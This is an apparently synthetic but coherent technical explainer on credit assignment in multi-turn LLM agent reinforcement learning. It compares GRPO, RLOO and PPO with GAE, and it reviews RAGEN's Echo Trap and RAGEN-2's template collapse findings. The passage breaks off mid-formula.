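# Group-baseline credit assignment in multi-turn agentic reinforcement learning

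## How a group baseline assigns credit over many turns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and an update to the program's parameters makes whatever led to high rewards more likely. For large language models, one family of methods compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers one maths question several times, and the average reward of those answers serves as a baseline. Training then makes answers that scored above the baseline more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. The method that GRPO replaced needs a second neural network to supply the baseline.

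A maths answer is one piece of text with one score, so it is fairly clear what the score refers to. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by opening files, running commands or searching the web. It reads the result of each action and acts again, often dozens of times before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded. Deciding how much each action contributed to the final reward is the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) attributes this problem to the long delay between actions and their effects on reward. A plain group baseline gives every action in an attempt the same credit, regardless of how much each one contributed.

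### The agent loop and the policy gradient

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard notation for the agent-environment loop. At turn $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, such as a web page or the output of its last command, and writes an action $a_t$, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, is a trajectory (or rollout), and its number of turns is its horizon.

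Many agent tasks give only an outcome reward, so $r_t$ is zero until the end, when the agent receives 1 for success or 0 for failure. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an attempt can run to 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and that final reward is the only feedback on all of them. The transcript also includes tool replies, which the model did not write. *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for search agents, therefore masks the search engine's results and updates the model only on its own reasoning, queries and final answer.

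The model itself is the policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move $\theta$ so that the expected reward rises fastest. In plain words, let the model act, then go through its actions and make each one more or less likely in proportion to a weight:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

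The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the direction of parameter change that would make action $a_t$ more likely. It is weighted by the advantage $A_t$, whose magnitude scales the change and whose sign determines whether the change makes the action more or less likely.

Schulman and colleagues list several weights that can be used. The crudest is the total reward of the trajectory, as in REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Another is the reward that comes after the action, with or without a baseline subtracted. A third is the true advantage, if it is known, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. All of these give the same gradient on average, but they differ in how widely single samples scatter around that average. The true advantage comes close to the least scatter possible.

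With a raw reward of 1 or 0, a failed attempt changes nothing and a successful one makes everything in it more likely, blunders included. Subtracting a baseline $b$ lets failures count as well. It also leaves the average gradient where it was, because the probabilities of all possible actions must sum to one:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; b \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

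*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives this derivation for language models. It holds as long as $b$ does not depend on the action being judged.

### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO

For one task, the training code samples a group of $G$ trajectories with final rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Call their mean $\bar R$ and their standard deviation $\sigma$. GRPO and its two closest relatives turn these rewards into advantages as follows:

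$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i-\bar R, \qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Whichever formula is used, $A_i$ applies to every token that the model wrote in trajectory $i$. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer-grained version, process supervision, in which a separate reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. This requires a model that can grade single steps reliably, and nobody has one for many agent tasks.

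In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models that learn from human preferences. Each trajectory's baseline is the mean reward of the *other* trajectories, so the independence condition holds exactly. The GRPO mean includes the trajectory's own reward, which breaks the condition slightly but only changes the scale of the update. Liu and colleagues show that multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by $G/(G-1)$ gives the RLOO advantage. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show that the expected update with a mean that includes the trajectory itself is $(1-1/G)\,g$, where $g$ is the true gradient. For a group of four, the expected update is three quarters as long as the true gradient and points the same way, so a larger learning rate makes up the difference.

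The method is formally the same when a trajectory has many turns. For example, *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) derives RLOO for agents that research a question over many steps. The result is a sum over all steps of a trajectory, in which the same advantage multiplies every term.

GRPO wraps its advantage in a safeguard from the older method, PPO. Training code often takes more than one update from the same batch, so the model that is learning drifts away from the model that produced the trajectories. Let $\rho$ be the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability at sampling time. The objective is then

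$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

which removes the incentive to push $\rho$ beyond a narrow band around 1. The original GRPO also adds a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler or KL term) for straying from a fixed reference model.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), proposed by Liu and colleagues, removes two steps from the original GRPO, the division by $\sigma$ and the division of each response's contribution by its length in tokens. Dividing by length gives a long failure a smaller penalty per token than a short one. For example, a failed trajectory with 20,000 tokens of the model's own text gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of one with 2,000. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, responses kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth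 and made wrong answers substantially shorter. That experiment used single answers, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes forty useless turns.

### Four attempts at a three-turn task

Suppose an agent has to repair a program in three turns: open the file that contains the bug, work out what is wrong, and write the correction. It makes four attempts, which score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$.

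| Method | Successful attempt | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +1.00 | −0.33 |

In the second attempt, the agent opened the right file and diagnosed the bug correctly, but its fix was wrong. All three turns receive an advantage of −0.58, so the update discourages the two correct turns with the same weight as the wrong fix. If the successful attempt included a pointless detour, those turns received +1.73.

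The method can still assign useful credit, because comparing trajectories begins to separate good turns from bad ones, even though no single trajectory contains that information. Suppose the successful attempt also opened the right file, while the third and fourth attempts opened a wrong one. Over the group, opening the right file then receives a total credit of 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15, and opening the wrong file receives −1.15.

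The same thing happens on average over many groups. Suppose the agent opens the right file half the time, and succeeds in 40% of those attempts and 10% of the attempts where it opens the wrong one, for an overall rate of 25%. With Dr. GRPO's advantages and a baseline of exactly 0.25, the average push on opening the right file is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15. For the wrong file, it is 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15. Most attempts that open the right file fail and count against opening it, but the average push is still positive and equals the 15 percentage points by which the success rate after opening it exceeds the overall rate. A habit that doesn't affect the outcome, such as listing the directory first, is followed by success 25% of the time whether or not the agent does it, so its average push is zero.

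The drawback of this method is noise. The push toward opening the right file averages 0.15, but a single attempt contributes either +0.75 or −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.49. It takes about 43 attempts that open the right file for their average to be two standard errors above zero. If the choice of file mattered less, so that the right one led to success 26% of the time and the wrong one 24%, it would take about 7,700. Training does not need that certainty at each update, since errors in successive updates partly cancel, but it does need enough trajectories in total. That total grows with the inverse square of the turn's effect on the success rate.

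Long tasks make this worse because the outcome of an attempt depends on everything else the agent did in it. Schulman and colleagues write that the effect of one action is confounded with the effects of past and future actions. Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient's variance that grows in proportion to the horizon.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over enough trajectories to remove the noise. The plain group baseline is very noisy but, in its Dr. GRPO and RLOO forms, has no bias in direction. Much of the argument over critics is about whether to accept some bias to reduce the noise.

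### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves the sign and rank of every advantage within a group, but it changes how much each task counts relative to others. Compare a hard task, which the agent solves once in eight attempts, with an even one, which it solves four times in eight. Without the division, the absolute advantages add up to 1.75 for the hard task and 4.0 for the even one, so the hard task contributes 30% of the combined total. With it, the sums are 5.3 and 8.0, and the hard task's share rises to 40%. Very easy tasks gain in the same way. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. The update follows the gradient of a reweighted average reward, in which nearly hopeless and nearly solved tasks count for more, instead of the gradient of the average reward over all tasks.

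Giving lopsided groups extra weight can be defended as a sensible emphasis on rare successes. Feng and colleagues are wary of it for agents, because long horizons often produce such groups and the extra weight can destabilise the updates. They offer a version of their method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and report that it helps stabilise training in some of the harder agent settings.

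### Groups in which every attempt fails

A group baseline provides a learning signal only when rewards differ within the group. If the agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains only failures with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (GRPO's formula gives 0/0 here, so implementations handle this case separately or add a tiny constant to $\sigma$.) As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, such a group contributes no gradient apart from the KL term, and the same is true of a group in which every attempt succeeds. In a batch of 64 such tasks with eight attempts each, the agent would learn nothing from about 42 tasks, or 340 of the 512 trajectories.

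A 5% success rate is plausible for long tasks. An agent that gets each turn right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake finishes a 58-turn task about 5% of the time.

These zero-variance groups do not bias the update, because their zeros belong in the average and the occasional group with one success offsets them with a large advantage. But they waste trajectories, and the obvious remedy is a larger group. The chance of uniform failure drops to 44% with 16 attempts and to about 4% with 64. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that GRPO runs often take far more samples per prompt than other methods do. With maths answers capped at 1,024 tokens, 64 samples use at most about 65,000 tokens per question, whereas 64 ALFWorld attempts of 20,000 tokens each would use about 1.3 million.

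Another remedy is to discard uninformative groups. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, introduced Dynamic Sampling, which keeps drawing tasks until the batch holds enough groups with mixed results. *Rewarding the Unlikely* describes a similar method, in which a buffer collects trajectories with non-zero advantage and triggers an update only once it is full. Each update then carries more signal, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that Dynamic Sampling added about 25% to computation time on reasoning tasks and did not raise accuracy. That result may not carry over to agents, whose success rates can be much lower.

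### PPO's critic and generalized advantage estimation

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that is usually about as large as the model itself. The critic learns to predict the future reward from the current point $s_t$ of a trajectory. When the outcome reward is 1 or 0, its prediction $V(s_t)$ is an estimated chance of success, which can rise and fall from turn to turn.

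Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the technique of Schulman and colleagues, turns those predictions into advantages. Its building block compares the prediction before an action with what came after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the observed final reward minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is $\delta_t$ alone, so a turn's credit is the change it made in the predicted chance of success. Bootstrapping means using later predictions in place of the observed reward.

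The failed attempt from the example shows the difference. The critic might estimate the chance of success at 0.25 at the start, 0.50 once the right file is open and 0.80 after the correct diagnosis. The attempt then fails.

| Advantage of each turn | Turn 1 (right file) | Turn 2 (right diagnosis) | Turn 3 (bad correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| GAE, λ = 1 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
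| GAE, λ = 0.95 | −0.19 | −0.46 | −0.80 |
| GAE, λ = 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| GAE, λ = 0 | +0.25 | +0.30 | −0.80 |

A critic used only as a baseline still penalises the two good turns of a failed attempt, and it penalises the second more heavily than the group mean does. Only bootstrapping makes their advantages positive. It can do this from one trajectory, while the group method needs dozens, because the critic has already learned from earlier trajectories how valuable it is to have the right file open.

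That only works if the critic is right. Suppose it wrongly rates the state after turn 1 at 0.10. With $\lambda = 0$, the correct first turn then receives −0.15 in every trajectory that passes through that state, until the critic's estimate is corrected. With $\lambda = 1$, the error does not affect the credit for turn 1. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because even with unlimited samples it may leave the algorithm with a poor solution. They compromised on an intermediate $\lambda$, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists $\lambda = 0.95$ as the common practical choice.

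In language models, a setting of 0.95 quickly shrinks the weight of the final reward because PPO implementations usually count each token as a step. The reward reaches a token with weight $0.95^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens still to come, so the weight is only 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end. The training signal for the early tokens of a long response therefore comes almost entirely from the critic.

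### Why open projects dropped the critic

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, and many open projects set out to reproduce it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of those efforts, lists GRPO as the training method of Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, DeepScaleR and others. Wei and colleagues say the open-source community "largely abandoned critics". Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero were exceptions, as both used PPO.

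GRPO removes the critic in large part to save memory. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO for language models can require four models in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen reference copy, the critic and a reward model. In maths and code, a rule that checks the answer replaces the reward model.

The appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a more fundamental objection to using a critic, which has to predict the final reward from a partial response. This is hard when the only training signal is the outcome, and it gets harder as reasoning grows longer, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the beginning. DeepSeek also compared PPO with GRPO on the MATH benchmark, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and came close to it at $\lambda = 1$.

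At $\lambda = 1$ there is no bootstrapping, so this comparison is evidence against relying on the critic's intermediate predictions for long maths answers, but it does not show that using a critic as a baseline is harmful. DeepSeek's stated reasons for preferring GRPO at that point are that it avoids tuning $\lambda$ and training a second large network.

Ahmadian and colleagues had found much the same pattern a year earlier, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences and lower settings of $\lambda$ gave lower reward. They argue that a pretrained language model starts out strong, with its probability concentrated on a few sensible tokens at each point, so the noise that critics were designed to suppress is no longer a practical problem. Reducing that noise further is therefore not worth the added bias, although they write that it would be in a highly random environment.

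Both experiments used tasks with a single response. The closest evidence on agents from this period comes from *R-Search* (2025), which trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models to alternate between reasoning and web-style retrieval. GRPO converged faster than PPO and reached a higher reward, with the clearest advantage on the larger model and on questions that need several searches. *R-Search* attributes this to the critic, which is unstable early on, needs a warm-up phase and adds noise until then. That may well be true of a critic with no prior training, but it leaves open how one that was well trained beforehand would perform. Turn-PPO and SWEET-RL have since tried to improve the critic for agents by learning an estimate for each turn.

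Tasks with dozens of turns weaken the case against critics for two reasons. The agent's environment adds randomness, and each trajectory takes far more compute than a maths answer, so averaging out the noise takes a lot of compute. It is less clear whether a critic could do better. A passing unit test halfway through a repair is good evidence about the outcome, probably better than half a proof, but a web search that has not yet found the right page is hardly any evidence. It is therefore an empirical question for the training runs of 2025 and 2026 whether comparison within a group can still separate useful turns from useless ones, with a practical number of trajectories, when an agent acts dozens or hundreds of times for a single reward. If it can't, training needs a separate estimate of each turn's value, and it remains to be seen whether that estimate has to come from a learned critic.

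## RAGEN: early gains followed by repetitive reasoning

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study, trained small language models on three simple games and a simulated web shop. In the games, success rose at first, then the models' reasoning became repetitive and performance collapsed, a pattern the paper calls the Echo Trap. It appeared with both GRPO and PPO, which does not use a group baseline, so the study is stronger evidence that agent training is unstable than that the group baseline causes the instability.

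### StarPO and the four tasks

Wang and colleagues call their training framework StarPO (State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization). It takes the whole trajectory $\tau$, including the reasoning, the actions and the environment's replies, as the unit of optimisation, and maximises its expected total reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

StarPO assigns credit with an existing algorithm, either GRPO or PPO. For PPO, Wang and colleagues set $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, which removes bootstrapping. Their comparison of PPO with GRPO is therefore between a learned baseline and a group average, and it does not test whether a critic can give positive credit to the good turns of a failed attempt.

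| Task | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Chooses once between two options, such as "Phoenix" and "Dragon" | Phoenix always pays 0.15; Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target in a grid, and cannot pull it back | +10 for finishing, +1 for a box on target, −1 for a box off target, −0.1 per action |
| Frozen Lake | Crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole; only a third of moves go the intended way | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |
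| WebShop | Searches a simulated shop and buys a product that fits a request | Depends on the purchase |

The games used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and WebShop used the 3-billion version. In each round of training, the model made 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks, for a total of 128 trajectories. Each attempt had at most 5 turns and 10 actions. Training ran for up to 200 rounds, or 100 in WebShop. The step numbers below count these rounds, not turns.

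Five turns is a short horizon compared with the 50 that ALFWorld allows. Bandit has only one turn, so a collapse there cannot come from spreading credit over too many turns.

### What the Echo Trap looks like

The clearest examples come from Bandit. Before training, the model offered different theories about the names of the two arms. One response linked Dragon with patience and reliability and Phoenix with speed and creativity, while another guessed that Phoenix would pay more on average. By step 150, the responses were nearly identical. One reads "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", and the others repeat it with small changes and give no reason for the choice.

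Wang and colleagues suggest that training over-amplifies shortcuts the model already had. A phrase that happens to occur in rewarded attempts becomes more common in later ones, so it is rewarded more often, until it crowds out the alternatives. They compare this to earlier findings that models degrade when they learn from their own output.

These examples show that the reasoning has lost its diversity, but it would take a different measurement to show that performance has suffered. Dragon's average reward is 0.25 and Phoenix's is 0.15, so a model that always picks Dragon has found the best policy, and the reward gives it no incentive to keep explaining its choice. Reasoning did help in a separate test with new names, where models trained with it chose the better option 100% of the time, compared with 81% for models trained without it. When the names were misleading, the figures were 68% and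 56%.

In Sokoban, reasoning brought little benefit and the model gradually dropped it. The average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens at the start to 105 at step 100 and 90 at step 200. A model trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one trained with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that a sparse, delayed reward does not distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error. In one of their transcripts, for example, a three-turn attempt begins with the model writing that it has reached the target and will push the target itself. The second turn is also confused, but the third solves the puzzle. GRPO would reward the confused reasoning in the first two turns as strongly as the final push.

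Later papers have used the term "Echo Trap" more broadly. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) presents it as a central cause of collapse, although Wang and colleagues mostly describe what collapse looks like. *EvoTrainer* (2026) applies the term to software agents that work for more than 60 turns and still fail.

### Warning signs before the collapse

Wang and colleagues tracked four quantities during training. The average reward shows whether the agent is still succeeding. The reward spread is the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's choice of tokens is, and the gradient norm measures the size of the gradient behind each update. For the PPO runs they report the following steps:

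| PPO run | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at 40 | Collapses at 90 | Spikes at 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its low at about 70 | Peaks at 120 | Spikes at 170 |
| Sokoban | Drops at about 10 | Drops at about 10 | Spikes at 110 |

In Frozen Lake, the falling spread gave 50 steps of warning. Wang and colleagues found that recovery was unlikely after the gradient spikes, so the spikes came too late to serve as a warning. By then, even a small parameter change could shift the model's behaviour drastically.

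A falling spread is ambiguous, though, because attempts at a task earn similar rewards both when the agent keeps making the same mistake and when it has learned the task. In Bandit, the average reward kept rising for about 50 steps after the spread reached its low. In Sokoban, the two fell together, which left no time to react. Wang and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the spread "could be a reliable early signal" of collapse, but in their May revision they described it as an early indicator of convergence.

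Entropy is even harder to interpret. Repetitive text should have low entropy, and Wang and colleagues list a drop in entropy as one sign of the Echo Trap. But in the GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban, they associate collapse with rapid increases or erratic changes in entropy, while in the healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake, entropy declined steadily. The term "Echo Trap" may therefore cover two different failures, one in which the model settles on a stock phrase and another in which its output breaks down. High entropy doesn't prove that a run is healthy, either. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes template collapse, in which reasoning varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the task.

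Wang and colleagues read these indicators off the curves after the runs had finished, when they already knew which had collapsed. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a stricter test on agents that earned extra reward for correct predictions. The researchers fixed in advance an alarm rule that required falling entropy, near-perfect predictions and attempts close to the maximum length. It caught all three collapses in the held-out runs, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. This makes it plausible that collapse can be predicted, but the rule depends on a prediction score that RAGEN's agents did not have.

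### PPO and GRPO in each environment

PPO's critic delayed collapse in two of the games. According to the April version, GRPO began to collapse at step 20 in Bandit and step 10 in Sokoban. PPO's success rate held until about step 100 in Bandit and step 50 in Sokoban, although its average training reward in Sokoban had already dropped by then. In Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO. Both methods succeeded in WebShop.

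Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for each result. In Bandit and Sokoban, the critic probably gives smoother estimates of the reward. In Frozen Lake, the agent slips so often that similar positions can lead to very different outcomes. This makes their value hard to learn, and an unstable critic may then add noise to the updates. In WebShop, the model already has useful knowledge of language and shopping, so it succeeds often from the beginning and needs a critic less.

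RAGEN does not test any of these explanations directly. The Frozen Lake explanation could be tested by varying how slippery the ice is and measuring the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, those errors would add noise to the updates without biasing them, so the explanation holds only if the critic is a noisier baseline than the group average.

The Frozen Lake result may also depend on the set-up. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that PPO produced more consistent gains than GRPO on this game across different limits on interaction. It describes the game as a simple setting where the quality of a single step can be judged reliably, which is almost the opposite of what Wang and colleagues suggest. PPO's advantage did not carry over to more realistic coding and database tasks. By contrast, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) reused RAGEN's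 tasks and models in *TSR*. They chose PPO for Sokoban and GRPO for Frozen Lake and WebShop because GRPO was steadier on those two.

GRPO proved less stable in WebShop than it had first seemed. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used RAGEN's code as a base to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. Its GRPO runs often collapsed abruptly in both Sokoban and WebShop, particularly when Qwen3 wrote long reasoning. These results confirm the instability on larger models, although they are not a fully independent replication because the two studies share a codebase. They also suggest that a strong start does not protect an agent from collapse for long.

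### What StarPO-S changes

StarPO-S is the stabilised version of StarPO, and its main component is a task filter. After the 16 attempts at each task, the training code ranks the tasks by the standard deviation of their rewards and keeps only the top share. The idea comes from active learning, the study of how to choose the most informative training examples, which here are the tasks with mixed results.

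In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the rollouts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the whole run. Wang and colleagues adopted 25% as the default, which leaves two of the eight tasks in each round, but they caution that filtering this aggressively may not suit every environment. GRPO benefited only modestly. One likely reason is that GRPO already assigns zero advantage to a group with identical rewards. PPO still updates on such a group whenever the critic's prediction differs from the reward, so filtering removes some noise from its updates.

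But filtering also reduces the amount of training per step, which makes the delay hard to interpret. The unfiltered run collapsed after 100 steps of 128 trajectories, or 12,800. The run that kept 75% collapsed after 140 steps of 96, or 13,440. The run that kept half had used only 12,800 by step 200, when training ended. All three results are consistent with collapse after roughly 13,000 trajectories, regardless of which tasks the filter keeps. A run that dropped the same share of tasks at random would distinguish the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. The filtered runs did reach higher success rates, which suggests that choosing informative tasks has some benefit of its own.

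StarPO-S also includes a critic among its listed components, but the overall comparison in the April version doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the ordinary StarPO runs also used PPO and therefore had a critic. The evidence for the critic is the earlier comparison of PPO with GRPO.

StarPO-S takes two further changes from DAPO. The first, decoupled clipping or "clip-higher", raises the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability and leaves the limit on decreases unchanged. PPO usually clips the ratio $\rho$ to between 0.8 and 1.2. StarPO-S raises the upper limit to 1.28, so a token with a probability of 10% can rise to 12.8% instead of 12%. The second change removes the KL penalty. In PPO runs on Sokoban and Frozen Lake, each change raised peak success and delayed collapse. Removing the KL penalty should have worsened the results if excessive drift from the original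 model were the main problem.

Wang and colleagues also tried response masking and bi-level GAE, which estimates advantages across turns as well as tokens. Both improved results in Sokoban. RAGEN's *Updates* (2025) reports that bi-level GAE raised the success rate from 21% to 23.4%. On the study's usual 256 test puzzles, that would be about six more solutions, a difference that chance could produce in a single run.

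Even with stable training, the agents played poorly. Those trained with StarPO-S solved about 20% of Sokoban puzzles and 22% of Frozen Lake maps, while GPT-4o solved 28% and 27% without any training on them. Supervised training on solutions from a search algorithm reached 74.6% in Sokoban but only 23% in Frozen Lake. The Sokoban runs therefore collapsed while most attempts were still failing.

### How much the group baseline explains

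The group baseline probably made collapse happen earlier in Bandit and Sokoban, but it cannot be the root cause of the Echo Trap, since PPO collapsed without it. The pattern also does not require multiple turns. It occurred in Bandit, which is single-turn, and *EFRame* (2025) reports the same falling reward and spikes in gradient and entropy when a model trained with GRPO on Geo3k, a set of non-agentic geometry problems.

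GRPO also differs from PPO in dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify trivial differences in Sokoban. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail in the same way but one takes one action fewer, its reward is only 0.1 higher. GRPO still gives it an advantage of +3.87, the same advantage it would give a single success among 16 attempts, so the agent learns to fail in fewer actions. This could explain part of GRPO's early collapse, but not all of it. Li and colleagues varied the division, the KL penalty and the diversity of tasks in a batch, and none of these changes stopped the crashes.

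Comparisons with other critic-free methods also suggest that GRPO's weaker results have a more specific cause than the lack of a critic. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model played text adventures. On an easier set, PPO reached 88% and RLOO 51%, while GRPO barely improved on the untrained model. RLOO also uses a group baseline, so the baseline alone did not prevent learning. On a harder set, PPO still reached 59%, but every critic-free method collapsed, including RLOO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO and RLOO both reached about 98% on the easier set, compared with 79% for GRPO. The critic mattered most when the model was small and the task was hard, conditions that also apply to RAGEN's games.

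*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that GRPO often collapsed on search tasks, while PPO and plain REINFORCE, which has no critic, converged. *Gym-V* (2026) compared GRPO with two related methods on visual games including Sokoban and Frozen Lake. GSPO, which keeps the group baseline but clips whole responses instead of single tokens, was the steadiest of the three. However, *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that GRPO clearly beat REINFORCE++, another critic-free method, on three multi-turn benchmarks.

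Some causes of collapse have nothing to do with credit assignment. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists numerical instability and trajectories unlike the model's earlier training data alongside sparse rewards, and *RTPO* (2026) adds drift between the model that generates trajectories and the one that learns from them. Numerical instability is relevant to RAGEN because its code generated text with one program and computed updates with another, and such programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that these small differences alone can cause collapse. Wang and colleagues did not rule out this cause, which could affect both PPO and GRPO.

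The group baseline does seem to affect whether an agent can recover. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a 3-billion-parameter model that was doing well at step 50 and scored zero by step 150. At step 200 the average reward was −2 and every group had zero variance, so the policy had no learning signal to help it recover. A critic that still predicted a higher reward would have given those failures negative advantages and pushed the model away from them, at least until the critic learned to predict failure too.

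## RAGEN-2: varied reasoning that ignores the task

In the Echo Trap, a model's reasoning becomes repetitive, so a drop in entropy can sometimes reveal the problem. In *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), many of the same researchers described a failure that entropy does not detect, in which an agent's reasoning can still vary between attempts but no longer depend on the task. They call this template collapse and compare it to a student who memorises one essay structure and uses it for every question. In Sokoban, for example, a plan to walk to the box and push it onto the target fits every puzzle no matter how it is phrased, whereas a plan that avoids a wall to the left of the box fits only some puzzles.

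The standard experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO for up to 400 updates. As in RAGEN, each update used 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks, with at most five turns in Sokoban and Frozen Lake. PPO has a critic, so template collapse, like the Echo Trap, does not require a group baseline. But $\lambda$ was 1, so the critic again served only as a baseline.

### Variety within a task and across tasks

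Let $X$ be everything the model can read before it reasons at a given turn, and let $Z$ be the reasoning it then writes. A standard identity from information theory splits the variety of that reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ measures how hard the reasoning $Z$ is to predict without knowing the task $X$, and the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how hard it is to predict once the task is known. Their difference is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the task. Training code that monitors entropy tracks only $H(Z \mid X)$.

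Suppose there are four equally likely tasks, and the model has two equally likely lines of reasoning for each, eight in total. Then $H(Z)$ is 3 bits, $H(Z \mid X)$ is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 bits, which is enough to identify the task. If the model instead uses the same two lines of reasoning for all four tasks, the mutual information falls to zero, but $H(Z \mid X)$ is still 1 bit, so a monitor that tracks it would show no change.

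The two quantities define four regimes:

| | High mutual information | Low mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy within a task | Diverse reasoning: varies between attempts and fits the task | Template collapse: varies between attempts but would fit any task |
| Low entropy within a task | Compressed reasoning: nearly the same at every attempt, but fits the task | Low-entropy collapse: nearly the same text for every task |

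The stock phrases of the Echo Trap most closely resemble low-entropy collapse. Compressed reasoning may be harmless, since a model needs less variety in its approach once it has learned a task well. This is one reason a fall in entropy is hard to interpret without the other measurement.

### Matching reasoning to its task

Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so the researchers estimate it with a retrieval test. The code takes a batch of $P$ tasks with $G$ attempts at each, and computes how likely the model would have been to write each piece of reasoning in response to every prompt in the batch:

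$$L_{i,k,j} = \log p_\theta(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)$$

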